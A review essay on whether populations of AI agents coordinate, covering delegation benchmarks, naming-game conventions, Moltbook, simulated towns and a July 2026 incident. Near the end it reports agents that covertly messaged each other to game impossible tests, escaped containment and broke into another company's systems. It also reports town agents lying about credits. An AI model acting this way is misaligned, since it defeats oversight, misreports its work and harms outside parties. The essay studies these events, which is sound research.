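Trivedi and colleagues conclude that a strategy can undermine itself. They imagine rival AI booking systems that reserve restaurant tables nobody has asked for, to secure places for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables even though every system has met its own objective. They argue that better prediction won't solve this, because other agents also react to the predictions.

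A lack of responsive partners in training explains some of the experiments better than others. It fits o3's habit of bargaining with partners that would have gained more from free exchange. It explains less well why two copies with the same goal were confused about coordinates in the maze. If it were the whole explanation, models trained in broadly similar ways should fail to a similar degree, yet scores in Yadav and colleagues' game ranged from 6% to 79%. The paper that proposes this explanation reports no new experiments.

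Trivedi and colleagues also argue that markets will weed out uncooperative agents only if agents meet the same partners repeatedly, recognise them, and can punish bad behaviour before it does too much damage. But AI agents often deal with strangers through intermediaries, and a company can retrain an agent or rename it. The bonus that helped o3 suggests that paying for help can work, but in that case the researchers set the price and ensured payment.

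### Whether training to delegate closes the gap

One objection is that most of these models were not trained to collaborate, and most date from 2025. Companies have since begun training models to manage other agents. The best-documented case is Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot used reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to train an orchestrator that can run up to 100 subagents. One of Moonshot's measures was designed to detect orchestrators that only appear to divide the work. The survey found no other company that had publicly disclosed training an orchestrator this way.

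Training a model to use many agents does not necessarily make it a good manager. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could create subagents, assign work and combine the results but couldn't do the work themselves. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once but averaged 32.8, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4. However, it came second to GPT-5.4 on two of the three tasks that depended most on delegation. Overall, the models were weakest at combining the subagents' results. The test ran the agents on its own software, which may have put Kimi at a disadvantage.

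*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of delegation with cooperation between equals. As in the Stanford study, two requests affect the same program. Some pairs collide because the obvious way to meet one request breaks the other, although a careful programmer could satisfy both. Others are complementary, and the two pieces of code must fit together. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8.

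| Arrangement | Colliding requests | Complementary requests |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% |
| One agent that delegates each request to a subagent | 58% | 77% |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two agents at once, with the best messaging method | 32% | 77% |
| Two agents at once that can message and know both requests | 56% | 83% |

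Delegation did nearly as well as the single agent but never better, and it cost more. It works here largely because one agent still knows both requests. Agents that worked side by side as equals did much worse on colliding requests, even when they could talk. In 58% of the failures on such requests, each agent's code passed its own tests, but no way of merging the two passed both sets of tests.

In the last row, most of the gap closed when the researchers gave each agent its partner's request and told the pair to solve both problems together. This suggests that the pairs had lacked knowledge of each other's requests, a shared goal, or both. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects, though agents with a messaging channel could already have sent each other their full requests. Mediratta and colleagues also found that some pairs agreed on a correct design and then failed because each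 agent left the merging to the other.

Newer models have similar problems. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and compared the team with a single agent that served everyone. When the users had to share a limited computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the single agent. Larger teams also had more idle members. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

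These agents served users with competing wishes, so the results don't show how a team with one goal would do. A common goal doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, since Paliskara and colleagues point out that agents shared one in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Fairly simple changes also removed much of the gap. With a team lead told to maximise the total value of the work, teams of four and eight did better than the single agent. In a simulated clinic, more precise instructions raised the success of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for a single agent without those instructions. These results are hard to reconcile with the Stanford researchers' view that better prompting won't solve the problem. In both cases, though, people worked out what the team lacked and supplied it.

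The best evidence for coordination without such help comes from *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), in which agents could coordinate through a shared memory but nobody told them to. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, did so in all 50 of its runs. In a replication, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 also did so in all 50 runs, while the newer and larger Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 4 out of 50. Recent agents can therefore coordinate spontaneously in at least some settings, but general ability did not predict which models would do so.

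### If cooperation has to be trained

The 2026 results suggest that newer models can delegate almost as well as they can work alone, while cooperation between equals, which patchwork AGI mostly depends on, remains unreliable. An orchestrator creates its subagents, knows the whole task and can overrule them. In an open network, agents belong to different owners, and each knows only part of what is going on. Training an agent to manage its own subagents may do little to prepare it for negotiating with an unfamiliar agent.

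If capable agents still have to be trained to cooperate, someone has to choose the partners they practise with and decide what counts as success. The resulting teamwork would hardly be emergent by Krakauer and colleagues' stricter standard, because people trained the agents to produce it. It could still be emergent in Bedau's weaker sense, because a population of agents trained to cooperate might develop arrangements that nobody could have predicted without running the system. Similarly, adults teach children to share and take turns, and those children grow up to form markets and clubs that no teacher planned.

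How much human design such a network would need depends on how well the training transfers. *CollabBench* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a small model to work with simulated partners that behave in different ways, and tests it in some scenarios that were not part of its training. A harder test would pair a trained agent with other companies' agents on an unfamiliar kind of work. If the skill carried over, a few companies could make self-organising networks possible just by training their models to cooperate better, perhaps without intending to. Otherwise, people would have to redesign the cooperation for each new kind of work.

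## Shared conventions and biases that no agent was given

Populations of agents can settle on a shared choice without training in teamwork, an appointed leader, or instructions about what to choose. Researchers have measured this mainly with a simple exercise called the naming game.

### How the naming game works

Computer scientists have used the naming game since the 1990s to study how a community comes to share a word when no authority decides it. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) adapted it for language models in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, the study behind the City St George's announcement mentioned earlier. *Science Advances* published it in 2025. A typical population had 24 copies of one model, and ten letters served as the possible names. The game goes as follows:

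1. The software picks two agents at random.
2. Each agent chooses a name without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the names match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent remembers both choices and the result, but only for its own last five meetings.
5. The software picks another random pair.

The instructions describe a game between two players and never mention a population, and agents earn nothing extra if the whole group agrees. Most early meetings fail because the agents choose more or less at random. But once a name has produced a few matches, more agents remember it as successful and choose it again, which produces more matches and eventually drives out the other names. All four models in the study reached a convention shared by the whole population, three of them within about 15 rounds. In further tests with one model, groups of up to 200 agents took a similar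 number of rounds.

### A bias that single agents don't seem to have

Some of the ten letters won far more often than others, although all were equally good names and each should have won about a tenth of the time. The favourites differed from model to model. The order of the letters can't explain this, because the software shuffled the list for every choice. Sometimes the agents start with a favourite. When the pool was the whole alphabet, most agents chose A before they had interacted with any others, and the population settled on A.

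The results with only two names, Q and M, are harder to explain. In 10,000 trials with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 70B chose M 5,079 times, which is close to an even split. Yet all 40 populations of that model settled on M, as did all 40 populations of Llama 3 70B and 36 of the 40 for Llama 2 70B. Of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40 populations, 26 settled on M and 14 on Q, which is weak evidence of a bias, since 40 fair coin flips would give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time.

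Flint Ashery and colleagues traced the bias to the way agents respond to their memories. A Llama 3.1 agent nearly always repeats a name after one match and switches after one mismatch. Neither habit favours a letter, but a bias towards M appears after two mismatches in a row. An agent that failed with M and then Q returns to M 85% of the time, while one that failed with Q and then M returns to Q only 45% of the time. By the third meeting, agents choose M about 56% of the time overall. More of the matches are then on M, so more agents remember it as a success, and its lead grows until every agent uses it.

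So each agent had the bias from the start, but testing agents with empty memories couldn't detect it. The slight preference appeared only after certain histories, and interaction turned it into a near-certain outcome for the group.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

The researchers also tested how firmly a population holds on to its convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only one name, then added a committed minority of agents that always used the other name. The table shows how many committed agents it took to convert the rest. M is the stronger name, the one populations tend to settle on by themselves.

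| Model | Group size | To overturn Q (weaker) | To overturn M (stronger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Similar experiments with people found a threshold of about 25%. Claude's is close to that, but the other models' thresholds vary too widely for the human figure to be a good guide. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned Q without any committed agents, while Llama 2 populations gave up M only when two-thirds of their agents were committed. The low figures for Llama 3 may partly reflect its shorter memory, which was limited to three meetings in this test.

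Bin Tareaf (2026) found a similar spread among smaller models in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*. Of nine models that formed conventions and took this test, two gave way to a minority of 20%, two to 30% and three to 40%. The other two did not give way even at 40%.

### Whether the agents are repeating what they have read

Language models were trained on a great deal of text about human conventions, probably including research on games like this one. In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) argue that the agents may just be reproducing known results. They gave the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked what the game resembled. Most models identified it as a coordination game and answered that the best move after a match is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the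 players would converge, though less reliably. If the agents learned in training how such games end, their agreement may reveal nothing new.

In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) report that when they asked the models who they were playing against, the models always said a single opponent. Sticking with the first successful name makes sense against one opponent, but it would prevent agreement in a population, because different pairs first succeed with different names. The results with committed minorities are also hard to explain as memorisation, because agents following a script about stable conventions would have kept the established name.

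The reply is a good answer to the idea that the agents had memorised the ending, but it doesn't show that their habits are free of human influence. One of the original experiments suggests they aren't. The researchers tested a version of Llama 3.1 that had been trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. They gave it two random strings of letters and digits as names, chosen so that it had almost no initial preference. By its second meeting, it favoured one of them 63% to 37%. The bias therefore doesn't depend on training to follow instructions, and its most likely source is the text the model learned from, most of it written by people.

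Bin Tareaf's experiments show another way agents can appear to negotiate more than they do. When all agents saw the names in the same order, conventions formed very quickly. When each agent saw its own random order, seven of eight models still reached a convention every time, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The eighth reached one in two runs out of three. Bin Tareaf concludes that the agents had been relying on a shared preference for certain names, not on their positions in the list, and that they did negotiate once the shuffling disrupted that preference. A shared preference is less likely to explain the two-name results in the 2025 study, where agents with an empty memory chose Q and M about equally often.

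Ten of the twelve models usually formed conventions in the standard version of the game. Whether a convention formed also depended on details that should not matter. The small model Phi-3 formed one in 90% of runs when a sentence described each agent's character, but in none when a table gave the same description.

### A thousand agents that follow the majority

Agents in the naming game earn points for matching. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) removed that incentive in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, which *Science Advances* published in 2026 under a slightly different title. Half the agents begin with the opinion "k" and half with "z". At each step, the software picks one agent, shows it a list of the other agents and their current opinions, and prompts it to choose which opinion to support. The agent has no memory, gets no reward, and isn't told to agree with anyone.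 The researchers also swapped the letters at random so that any preference for one letter would cancel out.

In groups of 50, agents using GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs. Agents using GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nine of the ten models in the study, one formula gives a good approximation of the chance that an agent will choose the first opinion:

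P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

Here m is the number of agents who support the first opinion minus the number who support the other, divided by the size of the group. The function tanh turns any number into a value between −1 and 1. The majority force, β, measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

Suppose 30 of 50 agents support k, so m = (30 − 20) / 50 = 0.2. If β is 0, the next agent chooses k half the time. If β is 1, it chooses k about 60% of the time, which reproduces the existing split. If β is 3, it chooses k about 77% of the time, so k gains supporters, and its larger lead attracts more. A lasting majority can therefore form only when β is above 1.

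Physicists use the same formula to describe magnets. In the Curie–Weiss model, each atom is a tiny magnet that points up or down and tends to line up with the average of the others, while heat disturbs it at random. Above a critical temperature the atoms' directions stay mixed, and below it most of them line up and the material becomes magnetic. A strong majority force is equivalent to a low temperature. The stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues for emergence requires a simpler description of the whole that still predicts what it will do. This is a good example because one number for each model and group size predicts whether hundreds of agents will agree.

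Complete agreement is harder to reach than a lasting majority, because random choices keep producing a few dissenters. De Marzo and colleagues calculate that it requires a β of at least about half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. But for most models, β falls as the group grows. It dropped below the required value at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the required value at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Models that scored higher on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning could generally agree in larger groups.

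These limits apply to unanimity, which is a demanding standard. At Llama's limit of 30 agents, the formula still puts about 96% on the same side on average. A group slightly above the limit would probably have a few dissenters rather than an even split, though β may keep falling in much larger groups until no majority lasts.

Researchers disagree about why the majority force weakens. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes it to perception, because agents recognise a large majority in a group of any size but have more trouble detecting a narrow one as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had asked models directly which letter was more common in a list. On nearly balanced lists of 501 letters, GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 80% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 75%, although GPT-4 Turbo was far better at reaching agreement. Models can evidently identify a majority when asked and still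 not follow it, so perception is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The limit may also apply mainly to older models. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), a follow-up by De Marzo's team, found that the majority force of three newer models stayed about the same or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 agents to 500.

De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 150 to 300 stable relationships. Öz (2026) notes in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* that this estimate is disputed and that human groups depend on relationships, institutions and shared goals. The agents only read a list of letters. A thousand people who could see one another's votes might also agree on a letter, so the comparison is not good evidence that agents coordinate better than people.

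### How adding agents changes the outcome

Ariel Flint, who led the 2025 naming-game study, next examined how a group's bias depends on its size. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (PNAS, August 2026), Flint, Aiello and colleagues had agents choose between two words, using eleven pairs with social associations, such as "her" and "his". They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model.

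Running thousands of language-model agents is expensive, so the researchers replaced them with a table of probabilities. An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five meetings can have 1,365 possible memories. For each one, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word. A simple program that looked up these probabilities to play the game produced results that closely matched those of the language-model agents.

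In groups of 24, interaction amplified some preferences, created others where single agents had none, and reversed a few. Single agents from all four models had nearly the same preference between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

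Larger groups were more predictable. Single GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but the chance that a group would settle on "African" grew with its size:

| Agents in the group | Chance of settling on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% (rounded) |

In a group of three, one or two lucky matches can decide the outcome. In a large group, the luck of different pairs averages out, and a slight bias in how agents respond to their memories decides it. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In a few cases, agreement broke down. Large Llama populations often failed to settle on either "less" or "more", or on either "old" or "young".

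For very large populations, Flint and colleagues describe the game with an equation that leaves out chance altogether:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k. The first term on the right removes agents whose memory changes because of another meeting. The second adds the agents that arrive at memory k, summing over every possible meeting between an agent with memory i and one with memory j. Pₖ(i, j) is the chance that such a meeting leaves the first agent with memory k. Since all agents start with empty memories and the equation has no random element, the population always follows the same path.

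This result seems at odds with De Marzo's, in which large groups of older models found it harder to agree. But the agents in that study saw everyone's opinion at once and had no memory, while agents in the naming game learned from one partner at a time. Whether more agents help or hinder agreement depends on what each agent can see.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that a regularity is a norm only if repeated runs under the same conditions can produce different regularities. Above the critical population size, every run produces the same one, because interaction amplifies the agents' preferences from training until they determine the result. In this sense, a very large population of identical agents is less free to form its own conventions than a small one.

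Flint and colleagues conclude that tests of single agents can miss what a group will do. This is true of the usual test, which asks an agent for its preference once, with no history. But the full table of 1,365 responses also came from models tested alone, and the table and the rules for meetings were enough to predict how the populations behaved. This is weak emergence in almost exactly Bedau's sense, since the result follows from the parts but is hard to work out without running the system.

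The method works because the game is small. With ten names instead of two, an agent could have about 10 billion possible memories. Agents that exchange ordinary sentences could have far more, so no table could list them all, and evaluators would have to test whole groups. Flint and colleagues tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices, and the bias still grew with the size of the group. They have not yet tested populations that mix different models, as an open network would.

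They use "collective misalignment", the term in their title, for any gap between what single agents prefer and what the group settles on, whether or not the group acts against human values. A group that replaced a prejudiced preference with a fairer one would also count as misaligned.

### What agreement is worth

These experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that agents can coordinate without central direction. The effect appears in many models, and researchers can measure it, predict it and change it by altering the group. People also form and overturn conventions through similar local interactions.

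Agreeing on an arbitrary letter solves no problem, since any letter would do and a program could assign one in a single step. Once everyone uses the same letter, any agent's choice can be used to predict all the others, which is redundancy, not synergy. De Marzo told Öz that the results show "a basic ingredient is in place", not that agents can work together on complex tasks.

Following the majority can be harmful when a question has one right answer. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes another experiment by De Marzo's team. Models that always answered simple visual questions correctly when alone began giving wrong answers after reading that a group of other participants had chosen them. The tendency that helps agents agree on a name could therefore make them less accurate as a group.

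Conventions are still useful for real work. In the maze experiment described earlier, two agents failed because one gave the row first and the other the column, and a shared convention would have prevented the mistake. However, agents in the naming game know that they have to agree on names and learn after every meeting whether their names matched, while the agents in the maze didn't notice that they needed a convention.

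## Whether large populations of agents organise themselves to solve problems

In the naming game, researchers set up every meeting. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, came closer to leaving a population to itself. It works like Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment on one another's posts and vote on them. The rules allow people only to watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that activates an agent at intervals to read the site and decide whether to write something.

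More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean religion called Crustafarianism, wrote manifestos against humanity and appeared to be inventing a secret language. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, recounts that Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity". *Agents in the Wild* claimed that human-like institutions appeared on Moltbook within days.

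The population was much smaller than it looked. Security researchers found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents then registered, an average of 88 each, and that a person could post directly under any agent's name. Most accounts were also inactive. For *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected posts and comments from the site's first eight months and found that only about 185,000 agents had written anything.

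### How much of Moltbook came from people

Li looked for human influence in the timing of posts. The standard settings told agents to wait at least four hours between visits, so an agent left alone should post fairly regularly, while a person can make it post at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. Gaps of 3, 4 and 5 hours give a result well below 0.5, which Li classes as autonomous. Gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours have the same average but give a result above 1, which Li classes as human-influenced.

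Li could classify the 9,838 accounts that posted at least five times in the first two weeks. Li's method classified only 15.3% as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li then found the first account to post about each of six famous themes, and compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach took the site offline for about 44 hours.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | Fall in the theme's share of posts after the shutdown |
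|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold |
| Posts about "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

Li concludes that people were behind the first four. The fifth came from Moltbook's instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today". Li reaches no conclusion about the origin of the secret languages. None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account.

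The evidence from the shutdown is weaker than Li suggests. Li attributes posts about "my human" to the site's instructions and not to people prompting their agents, yet these posts fell more sharply than posts about consciousness. A fall could also mean the novelty had worn off. Li also gives conflicting descriptions of the reopening. In one, irregular accounts came back first and made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In another, the regular accounts resumed before people returned, although every agent needed its owner to reconnect it.

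Li could not check how often the timing method was wrong, because none of the posts had a known origin. The regular accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, or about once every two hours, which is too often for an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit, so some of them were probably running other scripts. Still, other evidence suggests that people were heavily involved. Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026), in *The Moltbook Files*, cite an earlier analysis in which activity peaked during business hours in North America and Europe. Li also found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in one part of the data, almost all on a single day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

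Even perfectly regular posting would not make an agent independent. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent could post for weeks without a prompt and still express its owner's ideas.

Apart from the famous cases, the agents' interactions were numerous but shallow. Li found that 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in human social networks.

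### What happened when researchers asked for answers

Agents whose conversation is shallow might still solve problems together if somebody gave them one. Li and colleagues tested this in their Superminds Test, published in April 2026, when Moltbook had more than two million registered agents. (Ning Li, who wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*, was not involved.) They created probing agents, accounts that looked like ordinary members, which posted tasks with known answers and then stayed out of the discussion.

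The test had three tiers. The hardest used questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems from many fields. The middle tier used primary-school mathematics but split the necessary facts between comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total score over four years, while separate comments gave the number of games per year (40) and the points per game (21). An agent that read everything could calculate the answer, 4 × 40 × 21 = 3,360. In the easiest tier, an agent only had to read the last number in a discussion and post the next one.

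| Task | Posts | Posts with no reply | What the replies contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard questions | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct answer on 4 posts (0.19%) |
| Mathematics with scattered facts | 103 | 90.3% | 11 correct answers in 17 comments |
| Counting | 50 | 70% | 6 correct numbers in 17 comments |

On the hard questions, GPT-5.2 alone scored 7.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 15.7%. Both models were common among agents on the site. When the researchers judged each discussion as a whole, the society scored only 0.14%, so it failed the test of collective intelligence described earlier.

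Nearly all of this failure came from agents not replying. On the 35 hard questions that received comments, agents answered four correctly, while GPT-5.2 alone answered five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone answered seven. These differences are too small to show that the agents who replied were much worse than a single model. In the middle tier, agents attempted the problem in 12 comments and were right in 11, so they could combine facts from several sources when they tried.

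The discussions added little beyond individual answers, though. Li and colleagues rated 76.5% of the comments on hard questions as superficial or irrelevant, and only 3.6% as correct reasoning. They also removed the comments that gave answers and showed the rest to nine models. With these comments, three models did better on the 35 questions, five did worse and one stayed the same.

The experiment shows that the agents didn't volunteer to solve the problems, but it doesn't show that they couldn't. Nobody had told them to answer exam questions, and they gained nothing by doing so. Many of the two million accounts were also inactive, so there were far fewer possible helpers. But discussion was also limited elsewhere on the site, with an average depth of only 1.5 levels even on the most popular posts.

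*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) similarly argues that collective intelligence depends more on how agents are connected than on how capable each one is. Moltbook's agents could connect with each other, but they seldom exchanged more than one message.

### Why a crowd can look human without learning

Two other studies of Moltbook seem to contradict each other. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), Li, Li and Zhou, who also worked on the Superminds Test, found no robust socialisation. They use the term to mean that taking part in a society changes how its members behave. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, however, found that Moltbook closely resembles human online communities.

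To look for socialisation, Li, Li and Zhou measured how similar posts were by turning each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They checked whether an agent's next ten posts moved closer in meaning to the ones with the most votes among its previous ten. The shift was no larger than when they shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post also had no measurable effect on an agent's own posts. No agents stayed influential for long, and when the researchers asked them to name influential members, agents gave inconsistent answers and sometimes made them up.

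This method would miss some kinds of learning, because an agent could pick up a useful fact without changing the subjects it writes about. Brach and colleagues also mention earlier research in which agents shifted towards the kinds of content that attracted votes. The finding is therefore good evidence that agents did not change much, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects.

De Marzo and colleagues studied the whole population of agents on Moltbook instead of individual agents. As on human sites, a few posts received a huge number of comments while most received hardly any. Interest in a post also faded at a similar rate. A ten-hour-old post attracted new comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. Some patterns were different. On Reddit, votes grow roughly in proportion to comments, but on Moltbook a post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes.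 Discussions with more comments also had more branches, but their chains of replies were hardly any longer.

Both studies can be right because the overall patterns don't require any agent to learn. If a site displays busy posts prominently, agents will comment on them, which keeps them prominent and attracts more comments. A few posts will become very popular even if every agent forgets each one immediately and never changes its habits. The resemblance to people then comes from limited attention and a shared list of posts, so it isn't evidence of shared thinking.

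### Agents that left notes for strangers

Researchers were able to test this explanation on a second group of agents which, unlike the first, had a common purpose. Between 24 May and 22 June 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating began to write on a few small German wikis, websites that anyone can edit. The agents were taking a timed test that asked for numbers from public statistics sites, usually in five or six rounds. Without being asked to help, agents in later rounds wrote down their questions and answers, which allowed others taking the same test to prepare. Each agent typically worked for an hour or two and could carry no memory into another run, but the wiki pages remained after its run ended.

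In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed 1,201 usernames used to write on pages about the test. They found that agents mostly copied whatever they could see. If a fifth of the latest edits were to one page, the next agent to write had about a one-in-five chance of choosing that page. Agents also copied parts of one another's usernames and the wording already on a page.

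The researchers then simulated agents that started a new page 26% of the time and otherwise picked a page at random from the last 100 edits. In the simulation, 2.8% of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1% of the real pages. The simulated agents did not choose pages by usefulness, but some pages still became popular because each new edit put a page back at the top of the list. Similar copying on Moltbook could produce human-looking patterns without socialisation.

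Copying also gave the wiki agents a common vocabulary and brought them to the same pages, where they could find help. The analysis explains where they wrote and how they worded their messages, but not whether their answers were correct or raised anyone's score. The agents did little to organise what they had collected. They never built an index, and 88% of the pages had no links leading to them. They shared answers, but there was little sign that they worked together to solve problems none could solve alone.

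### Simulated towns

The wiki agents had little time to build anything more elaborate. Agents in simulated towns run for longer and meet repeatedly. In Stanford's Smallville (2023), 25 agents lived in a virtual town and behaved in believably social ways. Project Sid (2024) placed much larger groups in the game Minecraft and reported that agents took on different roles, managed resources together and spread a religion.

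The 2026 news stories about AI societies were probably based on Emergence World, an experiment by the company Emergence AI. The company's own report, *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), describes five copies of one town, each run for 15 days with ten agents. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four models. Every town had the same roles and rules, including bans on theft, violence and arson. Agents needed energy to stay alive and could make laws by voting at the town hall.

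| Model | Agents alive after 15 days | Crime | Articles added to the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 12 |
| All four models | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Rose quickly until the agents died | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Very little | 0 |

The Grok town lost all its agents within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents also died, but with little fighting. They made proposals but never voted on them, and they failed to coordinate. All ten Gemini agents survived, although they repeatedly attacked one another and set fires, so peaceful behaviour alone did not determine whether a town's agents survived.

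The Claude town looks the best organised, with 332 votes on 58 proposals, but its agents may have been approving proposals automatically. Of those votes, 98% were in favour, well above the 85% at which Akkil and colleagues suspect automatic approval. The agents also deceived one another. The researchers confirmed 18 cases, mostly from financial records. Usually, an agent asked for credits and claimed to have none left when it still had some.

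The towns made laws but gained few new abilities. Agents could write new tools and make them available to everyone, yet they added only two across all five towns, and neither was widely used. In the mixed town, the survivors approved a plan to create another agent, designed a welcome procedure and published a letter to the newcomer, but the new agent never appeared.

The agents showed some signs of intellectual cooperation. One Claude agent in the mixed town published a statistical analysis of the residents' behaviour, cited earlier papers written there, including one by the town's other Claude agent, and made predictions that others could check later. Akkil and colleagues treat this as a self-organised research programme, but they don't vouch for its results. It therefore shows that agents can take up the practices of research, but not that they discovered anything.

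People supplied most of what made these societies possible. They wrote the agents' roles and the original constitution, built more than 120 tools, gave the agents private memories and public places to write, and set the 70% support a proposal needed to pass. The agents chose which laws to propose but did not invent the idea of government. People also left out an important part of government, law enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), a follow-up study, notes that reporting a crime at the police station had no effect and that nobody punished any crimes.

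The outcomes are also hard to attribute to the models with confidence. The published figures come from one run of each town, although Akkil and colleagues say other runs had broadly similar results. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best. The towns give examples of what agents may do over several days, but they had no task that a single agent could also attempt, so they don't show whether a group can solve problems better than its members.

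### The July 2026 incident

A much larger population had such a problem in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Many had received impossible tasks by mistake, so they shared the problem of how to get a passing score anyway. They divided up the work, and one agent became a leading coordinator, sending about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others passed on parts of their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments because the results might help the group. Along the way, the agents got past the limits meant to contain them and broke into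 another company's systems.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. This is the strongest evidence so far that a large population of agents can organise itself to solve problems. But nobody tested that judgement by giving one agent the same total amount of computation, or by running the same population without letting its members communicate. The agents also duplicated work, sometimes came into conflict, and did not achieve all their aims.

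### Shared goals, shared memory and contact

Three conditions help explain why these populations behaved so differently: whether the agents had a common goal, whether they had somewhere to store shared information, and how much they responded to one another.

| Population | Shared goal | Lasting shared memory | Density of interaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | None | Posts and comments | Low, with few real exchanges | Little joint problem-solving |
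| OpenAI agents on the wikis | Passing the same test | Wiki pages | Moderate, mostly through notes | Shared answers and vocabulary |
| Emergence World | Partly shared, as all needed energy | Laws and public posts | High, with ten agents in one town | Anything from stability to extinction |
| July incident | Getting a passing score | Messages and files | High, with frequent requests and replies | Divided work and probable group gains |

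Active agents wrote similar amounts on Moltbook and in the July incident, so volume doesn't explain the difference between the two. Excluding posts that bots had flooded with spam, Moltbook's active agents wrote about 50 comments each over eight months. The July agents each sent nearly 60 messages and files in about five days. Their activity was more concentrated, but they also used what other agents sent them, while most comments on Moltbook led to nothing further.

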